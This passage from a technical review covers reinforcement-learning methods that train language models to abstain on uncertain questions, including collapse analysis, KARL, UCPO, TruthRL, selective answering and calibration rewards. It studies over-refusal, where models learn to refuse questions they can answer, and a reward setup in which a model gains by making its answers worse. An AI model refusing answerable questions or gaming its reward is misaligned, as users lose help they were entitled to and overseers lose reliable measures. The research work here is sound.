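The training is meant to make the model abstain on questions it gets wrong. It does harm when the tendency to abstain spreads to questions the model could have answered. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how an update on one question affects the model's answers to others, and their results suggest it will spread this way.

### Why the pull back to the original model fails

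GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model looks like a safeguard against this. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail. In their analysis, the model gives each question a score *v* and answers with probability *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). Let *m* be the average number of points earned by answering, *v*₀ the original model's score and *β* the strength of the penalty. For a single question, training changes *v* at a rate of

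*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first term in the square brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back to the original model. The factor outside the brackets multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Both effects therefore shrink as answering becomes rare, so the model changes more slowly near total refusal, but nothing returns it to answering.

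The two forces balance only when *v* has fallen by |*m*|/*β*. With an average loss of 0.4 points and *β* = 0.001, the value Gao and colleagues used, *v* must fall by 400, which makes the probability of answering effectively zero. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty for refusing everything is only 0.001 × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points per question. A penalty calculated in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, so the model would still answer some questions, but standard training doesn't use it.

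The proof of collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering everything loses points on average, meaning that the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the answer threshold.
2. The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
3. Abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

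In the mathematical model, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, if every question had its own score, training would lower the scores of hard questions and raise those of easy ones, and the model would end up close to the intended threshold. Removing the third condition means training the model to report its confidence and withholding answers only afterwards.

When all three conditions hold, the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, so it improves quickly at first and then very slowly. The collapse may not be permanent, because the few remaining answers gradually shift towards questions the model gets right, and answering eventually becomes worthwhile again. But this recovery can take much longer than a normal training run.

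GRPO's normalization adds a further distortion when the model has almost stopped answering. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for errors. A penalty of 4.5, which should set a threshold of 0.82, then acts like a penalty of 1, which sets a threshold of 0.5. The model learns to give some answers that the developer wanted it to withhold, while training still suppresses answers with less than an even chance of being right. Some training software replaces groups in which every reward is the same with newly sampled ones, but this doesn't help either. Those groups had no effect to begin with, so replacing them doesn't change the expected push from the reward per response sampled.

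### Collapse on questions the model can still answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three random seeds and short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's accuracy was 15 to 35% on four fifths of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest. The model lost 4.5 points for each wrong answer. Even after the researchers allowed for grading errors, its average accuracy was about 46%, far below the threshold of 82%. They restricted the first token of each response to two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. Their training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't explain the result.

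The researchers then tracked 500 easy questions that weren't in the training set. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 before training to at most 0.008 after ten steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97% of these questions right on average, so it had not lost the facts.

Training on the hard questions taught the model to refuse the easy ones. When the researchers repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check. By the end of the original runs, the gradient from the reward, which determines how far each step moves the model, had fallen to 0, compared with 108 in a control run at the same step. The gradient from the pull back to the original model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

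Unlike the others, a single run with Qwen2.5-7B partly recovered. When offered the choice, this model already declined about half of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing about a third of the easy questions. Few developers would have waited that long. For comparison, Gao and colleagues' training set of 19,200 questions takes 150 steps with batches of 128.

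### What this implies for smaller models

Both of these models collapsed, and one late recovery doesn't show that larger models recover more easily. The theory suggests that small models are at greater risk, but this is inferred from its main condition, and no experiment has tested the inference directly. A model meets the condition when its accuracy is below the answer threshold, which is often true of small models asked about rare facts. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 41% of the Natural Questions it attempted and Qwen2.5-7B on 34%, both below the ternary reward's threshold of 50%. The sweep with Granite-3.3-2B fits the same pattern, since that model refused most questions once the threshold exceeded its accuracy.

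Model size matters here only because it affects accuracy. Zeng and colleagues trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for expressing uncertainty. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 19% accuracy on the test problems. When expressing uncertainty earned 0.5 points or more, it ended up expressing uncertainty on nearly every training problem. Qwen3-8B, which started at 75%, almost never did. Very large models may also have low enough accuracy for this to happen if the questions are obscure enough, as the mostly negative scores on AA-Omniscience suggest.

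A developer can change either side of the comparison by lowering the penalty or adding easier questions. But if the training questions are too easy, the model does not learn to abstain. Gao and colleagues used their own method to train Llama-3.1-8B on questions it already got right about 90% of the time. The trained model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

### KARL's changing reward

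That method, KARL, sets the reward separately for each group of responses. If any of the eight is correct, correct answers earn +1, while abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The reward for abstaining therefore depends on what the model can answer at that point in training.

In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +0.90, while KARL's reward gives it −0.38, the same as a wrong answer. But in a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, both rewards give the abstention an advantage of +2.65. KARL's reward therefore does not weaken the strongest push towards refusal. Llama trained with KARL's reward alone answered 36.0% of Natural Questions correctly, only slightly more than the 34.9% it reached with the ternary reward.

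The second part of the method deals with this push by dividing training into two equal stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, so the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward. The first stage improves the model's answers, and the second turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

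The table shows results on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions. Truthfulness is correct answers minus wrong ones.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
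| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Binary reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 | −26.0 |
| Ternary reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
| KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

With KARL, both Llama and Qwen gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than with prompting. But training on accuracy alone, with the same questions, raised Llama to 56.3% correct. Compared with that model, Llama trained with KARL gave 13.6 points fewer correct answers, a loss of nearly a quarter, and 27.0 points fewer wrong ones. It lost 0.50 correct answers for each wrong one removed, compared with 1.29 for withholding answers at random. For Qwen, the figures were 0.28 and 0.59. The refusals were selective, but a developer who compares KARL only with the untrained model will miss most of the loss in correct answers.

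Models trained with KARL also answered many more questions than those trained with the ternary reward, but they weren't clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. With the accuracy-trained Llama as the starting point, KARL closed 40% of the gap between random and perfect withholding for the share of questions answered, and the ternary reward closed 43%. For Qwen, the figures were 42% and 52%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the models answered different shares of the questions. The choice between the methods therefore depends largely on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, KARL is better for Llama and the ternary reward is better for Qwen. By the Rely score, KARL is better for both.

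The reward encourages some of the extra wrong answers. KARL treats abstaining as a mistake if at least one of eight responses is correct, which has a 57% chance of happening on a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time. With groups of four responses, KARL misses more of the questions that the model can sometimes answer, and Llama's correct answers fell to 32.2%.

KARL's results also depend on its schedule. When Gao and colleagues used the binary reward for every question in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the model finished with 44.5% wrong answers. Skipping the second stage left 31.4% wrong. With the default schedule, KARL avoided the early collapse at all three batch sizes. It also worked on a set of hard questions that Llama initially got right only about 10% of the time, ending with 43.0% correct and 18.4%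 wrong on the usual test. An initial accuracy of 10% is well below the threshold under which an abstention reward of 0 would normally lead a model to refuse.

### Adjusting the advantage instead

Two other methods leave the rewards unchanged and alter how GRPO turns them into advantages. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the Refusal Index) starts with the ternary reward and adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. The adjustment is −0.5 if three quarters of the attempts were right and +1 if all were wrong. *TIAR* adds it after normalization because changing the reward itself would shift the group's mean and standard deviation, weakening the signal from correct answers to hard questions. When the researchers changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell from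 67.1% to 66.3%.

TIAR discourages refusals on easy questions, but it strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65. The experiments provide little evidence on whether this is dangerous, because training lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions, with one random seed. The gains were also small. With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstaining than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 question sets. Flipping a coin for each set would give at least 17 wins 36% of the time.

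UCPO, from Zeng and colleagues, makes larger changes. It compares correct and wrong answers only with each other, then calculates the advantage of an abstention by multiplying the correct answers' advantage by

*γ* = [*w*/(*u* + *w*)] × (1 − *u*) − [*c*/(*c* + *w*)] × *u*,

where *c*, *w* and *u* are the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses in the group. With two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, *γ* is 0.42, so training encourages abstaining. With one correct answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, *γ* is −0.34, so training discourages it. The fixed reward has no such brake. When the researchers removed this adjustment but kept the rest of the method, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on about 80% of questions in both mathematics and multiple choice.

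With the full method, Llama abstained on 39% of mathematics problems, and its accuracy on those it attempted averaged 28%, up from 19% before training. On multiple-choice questions, it abstained on 47%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 44% to 59%. Many of the refusals were probably unnecessary, judging by a test with Qwen3-8B. A version of Qwen trained only for accuracy correctly answered 46% of the multiple-choice questions that the UCPO version had declined, compared with 73% of all the questions. The declined questions were harder than average, and some of the correct answers were no doubt lucky guesses.

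UCPO could also be less useful for rare facts because it discards any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer, including the group of seven wrong answers and one abstention. That removes the main cause of collapse that Gao and colleagues identified, but the model then learns nothing directly from questions it never gets right. When a small model is trained on rare facts, these questions may make up most of the training set, and they are the ones it most needs to decline. It would have to learn to refuse them from questions it gets right some of the time. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this on questions about rare facts.

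### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, used the same ternary reward that failed for Gao and colleagues with batches of 64, but there it reduced errors with little loss of correct answers. When Gao and colleagues reran TruthRL, the models abstained much more often than in the original, even excluding the run that collapsed. On Natural Questions without documents, Llama abstained on 25% of questions and got 43.8% right in the original, but abstained on 54% and got 34.9% right in the rerun. Qwen2.5-7B's abstentions rose from 52% to 83%, and its correct answers fell from 23.5% to 11.9%.

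In the rerun, Llama still refused mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Compared with prompting, it lost 0.09 correct answers for each wrong one removed, whereas withholding answers at random would have lost 0.70. But the two groups' training differed in several ways. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and had the model reason step by step, while Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and allowed at most 64 tokens with no reasoning. Neither group tested which difference mattered. The two results show that the reward alone doesn't determine how often the model refuses.

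Che and colleagues give three reasons TruthRL's success doesn't contradict their theory. First, TruthRL's penalty for an error is 1, and at that value GRPO's normalization doesn't shift the threshold. Second, TruthRL's training data may not meet the theory's main condition, particularly when the model has documents to consult. Third, a rising reward can be a sign of collapse.

The second reason is plausible for the runs with documents, where Llama was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it attempted, just above the threshold. But without documents, Llama was right on 47% of its attempts and Qwen on 39%, so those runs probably did meet the condition. The third reason doesn't fit, because a collapsed model answers almost nothing, while Llama still answered about half of the questions and Qwen about a third.

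A more likely explanation is that the push towards refusal was much weaker. On CRAG without documents, the untrained Llama lost an average of 0.04 points per question and Qwen lost 0.18. In Che and colleagues' experiments, answering everything would have lost about 2 points per question. The models in TruthRL may also have separated easy questions from hard ones better than the theory assumes, which would weaken the theory's second condition.

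The theory has other gaps. The main proof covers a simple decision rule with four adjustable numbers. An extension to whole responses requires answers and refusals to depend on separate parameters, which they don't in an ordinary language model. The experiments show that a real model can collapse anyway, but they used one family of models, a harsh penalty and questions chosen to meet the main condition. Che and colleagues also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing in its first token, so they didn't test models that, like most chatbots, write their refusals freely, perhaps after some reasoning.

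### Warning signs to log

Before training, a developer can compare the model's accuracy on the training questions with the answer threshold. If accuracy is well below the threshold, there is a serious risk of the model collapsing into refusing everything. During training, the developer should log the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses separately, because the average reward doesn't show which of them is changing. If the reward is rising towards zero while the share of correct answers is falling, the model may be collapsing.

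The most direct test uses a fixed set of questions, kept out of training, that the original model answers reliably. Coverage should stay high. If it drops, forcing the model to answer shows whether it has lost the facts or only stopped giving them. These checks need to start within the first few steps, since Che and colleagues' models had collapsed by step ten.

The makeup of the groups is also worth logging, starting with the share that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. The share in which every response abstains shows how much of the training signal is lost. With eight responses per question, this share is 43% when the model answers 10% of the time, 92% at 1% and over 99% at 0.1%. When nearly every response is an abstention, gradients close to zero mean that training has stalled, even though the reward curve looks stable.

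A developer who saves checkpoints often can return to one from before the model started refusing everything, then change the reward or the questions. This is quicker than waiting thousands of steps for a recovery that may not come. The same response is appropriate when the model never abstains.

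## Withholding low-confidence answers instead of training refusal

In selective answering, the model answers every question, and a separate program gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those that score below a cutoff. The user sees "I don't know" in place of a withheld answer, but the model never has to learn when to say it. Because refusing isn't an option during training, the model can't collapse into refusing everything. A developer can move the cutoff at any time, whereas changing what share of questions an abstention-trained model answers usually means retraining it.

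Selective answering is also a test of abstention training. If a program can pick out the untrained model's wrong answers just as well as the trained model can, the training hasn't improved the choice of what to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tried four confidence scores:

- The mean log-probability is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its final answer.
- P(True) is the probability of the word "True" when a second prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true.
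- Semantic entropy measures how widely ten further answers to the same question differ in meaning, and less variation counts as more confidence.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, at the answer's last token.

### What abstention training adds

At a given coverage, an abstention-trained model can have a lower risk than selective answering for two reasons. It may now give right answers to questions that the untrained model got wrong, or it may choose better which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two exactly with the formula

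risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *r*₀ is the untrained model's error rate when it answers every question, and *c* is the coverage. Answering ability, *A*, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions attempted. Distinguishing ability, *D*, is the share of declined questions that the untrained model would have got wrong.

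The invented model got 300 of 1,000 questions right before training and declined 600 of the 1,000 afterward. Training corrected no wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong, so *A* is −10/400, or −0.025. The model had got 550 of the 600 declined questions wrong before training, so *D* is 550/600, or 0.917. The risk is 0.7/0.4 + 0.025 − 0.917 × 1.5 = 0.40, which matches the 40% calculated earlier. With selective answering on the untrained model, *A* is always zero, because withholding an answer doesn't change it.

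Zhang and colleagues used this split to compare TruthRL with selective answering. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, with no documents to consult. They compared the methods at the same coverage for each model and question set. The table shows distinguishing ability averaged over the nine combinations. The value for random withholding is the untrained models' average error rate, calculated from the published risks.

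| Method of choosing what to decline | Declined questions that the untrained model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Random withholding | about 55% |
| Mean log-probability | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |

TruthRL and the untrained model with semantic entropy were both far better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Its answering ability was positive in all nine cases and averaged 5.07 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where both methods answered 72.7% of the questions, risk was 16.2% for TruthRL and 22.1% for selective answering. Compared with selective answering, TruthRL's better answers lowered risk by 6.1 points, and its slightly worse choice of refusals raised it by 0.2.

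The choice of score matters a great deal. Mean log-probability was barely better than chance, so a researcher who compared TruthRL only with this score would conclude that abstention training had taught the model a lot about its own limits. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) suggests why such a score can fail. A model that reasons before it answers has usually settled on an answer by the end of the reasoning, so it gives the final tokens a high probability whether or not they are right.

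The comparison slightly disadvantages TruthRL because its training teaches the model to answer some questions that the untrained model gets wrong. Selective answering can earn credit for withholding those wrong answers, but the trained model no longer has good reason to decline those questions. The effect is probably small, since the net number of corrected answers is only about a twentieth of the untrained models' errors.

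### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage is that it improves the answers, a developer can train for accuracy directly. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). They first train the model using GRPO with a binary reward, then compute a confidence score for each answer and withhold those that score below a cutoff.

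When TAPS used a probe as its score, its mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 lower than UCPO's. The next table gives the mean risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. Each row compares the methods at the coverage of the abstention-trained model. The TruthRL row averages three versions trained with different rewards for abstaining.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | TAPS, probe |
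|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.22% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the untrained model with a good confidence score. A developer who used either would have spent computing time on training and ended up with more wrong answers at the same coverage, as well as losing control of the cutoff. (The R-Tuning version here is the original one, with "I am unsure" counted as abstaining.)

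TruthRL comes much closer to matching TAPS. TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but these amount to nine cases tested three times, because TruthRL's coverage hardly changed with the reward. TAPS's average advantage also comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at greater length than the other two models. Its risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's on that model and 0.30 points higher on the other two. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the overall advantage shrinks to 0.17 points. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods are about equally accurate at TruthRL's coverage, and the main reason to prefer TAPS is that its coverage can be adjusted.

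Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's own signs of uncertainty less reliable, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. On Natural Questions, at R-Tuning's coverage, Llama's risk with semantic entropy rose from 32.1% to 34.8% after accuracy training. With a probe refitted to the trained model, it fell from 31.5% to 28.3%. The network still contained information about uncertainty, but Llama's sampled answers had become a poorer guide to it. Across all comparisons, accuracy training still lowered the risk of selective answering in 81 of 90 cases, by an average of 3.55 points.

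All three models have at least 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe a forerunner, ASPIRE (2023), which improved a model's answers and taught it to produce a separate score for judging them. Its developers used models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

### Training the model to state its confidence

Instead of using a separate score, a developer can train the model to write its confidence next to its answer. Damani and colleagues do this with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

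*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and only −0.01 with 10% confidence.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

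The second term disappears when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by picking a worse answer whose chances are easier to predict. Damani and colleagues show that other penalties for misstated confidence also work, as long as they are bounded. The logarithmic penalty is unbounded and can become so large that the model scores better with an answer certain to be wrong.

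The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight passages, but for some they had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the HotpotQA result, then the average over the other six datasets.

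| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Accuracy reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

When the model was trained for accuracy alone, its stated confidence was useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made that confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy, and did better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge the answers.

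If a model answers a fixed share of questions and withholds the rest, only the ranking of its confidence scores matters, and RLCR's results on ranking are more modest. On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the accuracy-trained model gave to its answer tokens had a ranking score of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. On the six other question sets, RLCR did better, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.60. RLCR also lets developers set the cutoff directly from the accuracy they need. If answers must be at least 75% likely to be right, the cutoff is 0.75, at least on questions like those in training. On the other six sets, RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

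Stating confidence makes responses longer. The RLCR model analysed its uncertainty before giving a number, which raised the average response from 92 tokens to 249. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the accuracy-trained model's 0.37. The shorter version may be the better choice on a phone.

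#### Why correctness needs the larger weight

Che and colleagues propose a similar fix for abstention collapse. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. Because the model always gives both an answer and a confidence, the training signal doesn't fade the way it does when a model stops answering.

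Their analysis also shows that the balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Suppose a right answer earns *α* points and the Brier penalty stays the same. A model that reports its confidence accurately then earns an average of

*αp* − *p*(1 − *p*).

With *α* = 0, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model gives it zero confidence. The model can therefore raise its score by making its answer worse whenever its chance of being right is below one half. With *α* = 1, which is RLCR's setting, the average score is *p*². Better answers always score higher, but the gain from a small improvement shrinks toward zero as *p* approaches zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 points, compared with 0.0575 when *α* = 2.

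Che and colleagues therefore conclude that *α* should be greater than 1. RLCR's equal weights did little harm to accuracy on HotpotQA, where the model learned to answer most questions correctly. A small model trained on rare facts would have many more questions with *p* close to zero, where the difference is largest.

Che and colleagues tested the repair with *α* = 2 on the same mixture of questions that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B collapse within ten steps, again with a threshold of 82%. At the start, the reported confidence exceeded this threshold on 47% of the easy questions, although the model gets more than 90% of them right. After 8,000 steps, that share had risen to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 68.5%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage rose from 42% to 98%, accuracy reached 94%, and the penalty fell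 to 0.05.

These results show that the models kept answering, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned which of their answers were likely to be correct. Reporting the same confidence for every question, equal to the model's average accuracy, would give a penalty of about 0.22 (0.685 × 0.315) for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one. The trained models' confidence reports did no better than that, assuming the accuracy and penalty figures cover the same questions. Much of the improvement may have come from the models becoming more accurate, perhaps by learning some of the answers in training.

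A small linear layer calculated each model's confidence from its internal state after the question, so a developer would need to run that layer alongside the model. The repair has not been tested with models that state their confidence as a written number, as in RLCR.

Even a perfect training method can't make up for a weak internal signal. In Che and colleagues' simulations, half the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance, and the threshold for answering was 82%. The best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions when the signal of each question's type was strong, but only 3.5% when it was weak. Using the trained confidence report led to 44.2% and 3.4% of the questions being answered, respectively.

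### Whether small models have a usable signal

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of five families. Before a model wrote anything, they computed a margin, which is the score of the most likely first token of an answer minus the score of the most likely first token of a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

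Half of the test questions were answerable and half were not. The margin separated the two with an average ranking score of 0.81, so the models had a good deal of information about which questions they could answer. They didn't make full use of it, since the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions and refusing on 29% of the answerable ones. The rate for unanswerable questions ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

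The researchers looked for the parts of the network behind this decision. They attached an adjustable gate to each candidate part and tuned the gates to widen the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied steady pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them, and kept the parts whose gates resisted. These parts form the "commit-abstain circuit", which contained between 2% and 12% of each network's parts. Those that push towards answering tend to come earlier in the network, while those that push towards refusing come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

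On the half of the questions kept for testing, strengthening the late parts by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they refused from 32.0% to 41.5%. The total number of mistakes hardly changed, which is the same tradeoff as making a model refuse more often on all questions.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit's activity than from amplifying the circuit. They trained a small classifier on this activity to decide whether the model should answer. The classifier decided correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 69.2% when using the sign of the margin. In the table, each pair gives the smaller model first.

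| Family | Parameters (billions) | Ranking score of the margin | Right decisions, margin | Right decisions, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 / 9 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 65.5% / 69.7% | 82.9% / 85.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 / 12 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 64.4% / 77.0% | 76.5% / 84.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3 / 8 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 62.3% / 65.1% | 75.5% / 82.0% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 / 14 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 71.4% / 75.3% | 81.5% / 82.9% |
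| Phi-4 | 4 / 14 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 70.5% / 71.1% | 78.5% / 84.0% |

The larger model had the clearer signal in every family, but the 3-billion-parameter Ministral did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The classifier improved the smaller and larger models equally, by about 12 points on average. With the classifier, the smaller model in each family made better decisions than the larger one did without it, except in the Gemma family, where the smaller model fell just short.

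Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals. The share of answerable questions refused fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, while the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. The classifier could have had an advantage because its cutoff was tuned on separate questions, while the margin's was fixed at zero. But a similar classifier that used randomly chosen parts of the network made the right decision only 69.4% of the time, so tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

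These questions are unlike those that a small model gets wrong because it never learned the answer. One of the three sets covers things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. In the other two, the model receives a passage or documents that lack the necessary information. A model can often recognise such questions from the text it is given. Nguyen and colleagues state that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A wrong answer about a founding year that the model has forgotten belongs to that category.

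The type of question can change which confidence score works. Semantic entropy, which matched TruthRL on factual questions, had an average ranking score of 0.53 here, close to guessing. One possible reason is that a model can respond to an unanswerable question the same way every time, and semantic entropy rates consistent responses as confident.

There is little evidence on forgotten facts for models below 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Che and colleagues fitted their linear layer to predict how often each model would answer a factual question correctly. The average squared error was 0.022 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.0025 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the larger model's internal state predicted its accuracy much better. This comparison covers only two models from one family. It fits the pattern Nguyen and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how much a 3- or 4-billion-parameter model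 could gain from selective answering on rare facts.

### The case for trained refusal

The strongest arguments for abstention training are practical. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" works in any software that can run it, and deciding whether to answer takes a single pass. Computing semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers to each question and using another model to compare their meanings. That may be acceptable on a server, but on a phone it would multiply delay and battery use.

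A probe needs much less computation because it adds only one small calculation. But it requires access to the network's hidden states, which many programs for running models don't provide, and the developer has to refit it whenever the model changes. A company that releases a small model for others to use can't be sure they will keep the probe attached. Selective answering also requires the model to generate a complete answer before the system decides whether to show it, while a trained model can decline in its first few words.

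Like trained refusal, stated confidence needs no access to the network's internals, and a few lines of code can read the number and apply the cutoff. But the model still has to produce an answer and a confidence for every question, even when the application will withhold the answer.

At a single fixed coverage, trained refusal may not reduce accuracy. TruthRL had about the same risk as TAPS on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it needed no extra component. But the developer can't reliably choose the coverage of trained refusal in advance, and different applications may need different coverage.

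Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding a probe to Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS when it answered few questions, but TAPS did better at coverage close to TruthRL's own. On TriviaQA, there was little difference. The probe could make the trained model withhold more answers, but it could not recover answers to questions the model had already refused.

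## Testing refusals on new subjects, formats and prompts

Researchers usually test abstention training on questions and prompts similar to those used in training. But people ask a small model about other subjects, in other formats, and often without mentioning "I don't know" as an option. Developers may also train the model further before releasing it. After any of these changes, a model that refused the right questions on the original test can refuse too many questions or none at all.

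### New subjects and formats

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Natural Questions, then tested them on other question sets, including BioASQ (biomedical questions) and the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table gives correct, wrong and abstaining responses as percentages of all questions. Their method, KARL, rewards abstention only when every sampled answer is wrong.

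| Test and training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, untrained | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 |
| R-Tuning | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 22.7 / 2.1 / 75.2 |
| RLKF (preference training) | 43.3 / 29.1 / 27.6 | 35.3 / 57.7 / 7.0 |
| Ternary reward | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 |
| KARL | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, untrained | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 88.0 / 11.1 / 0.9 |
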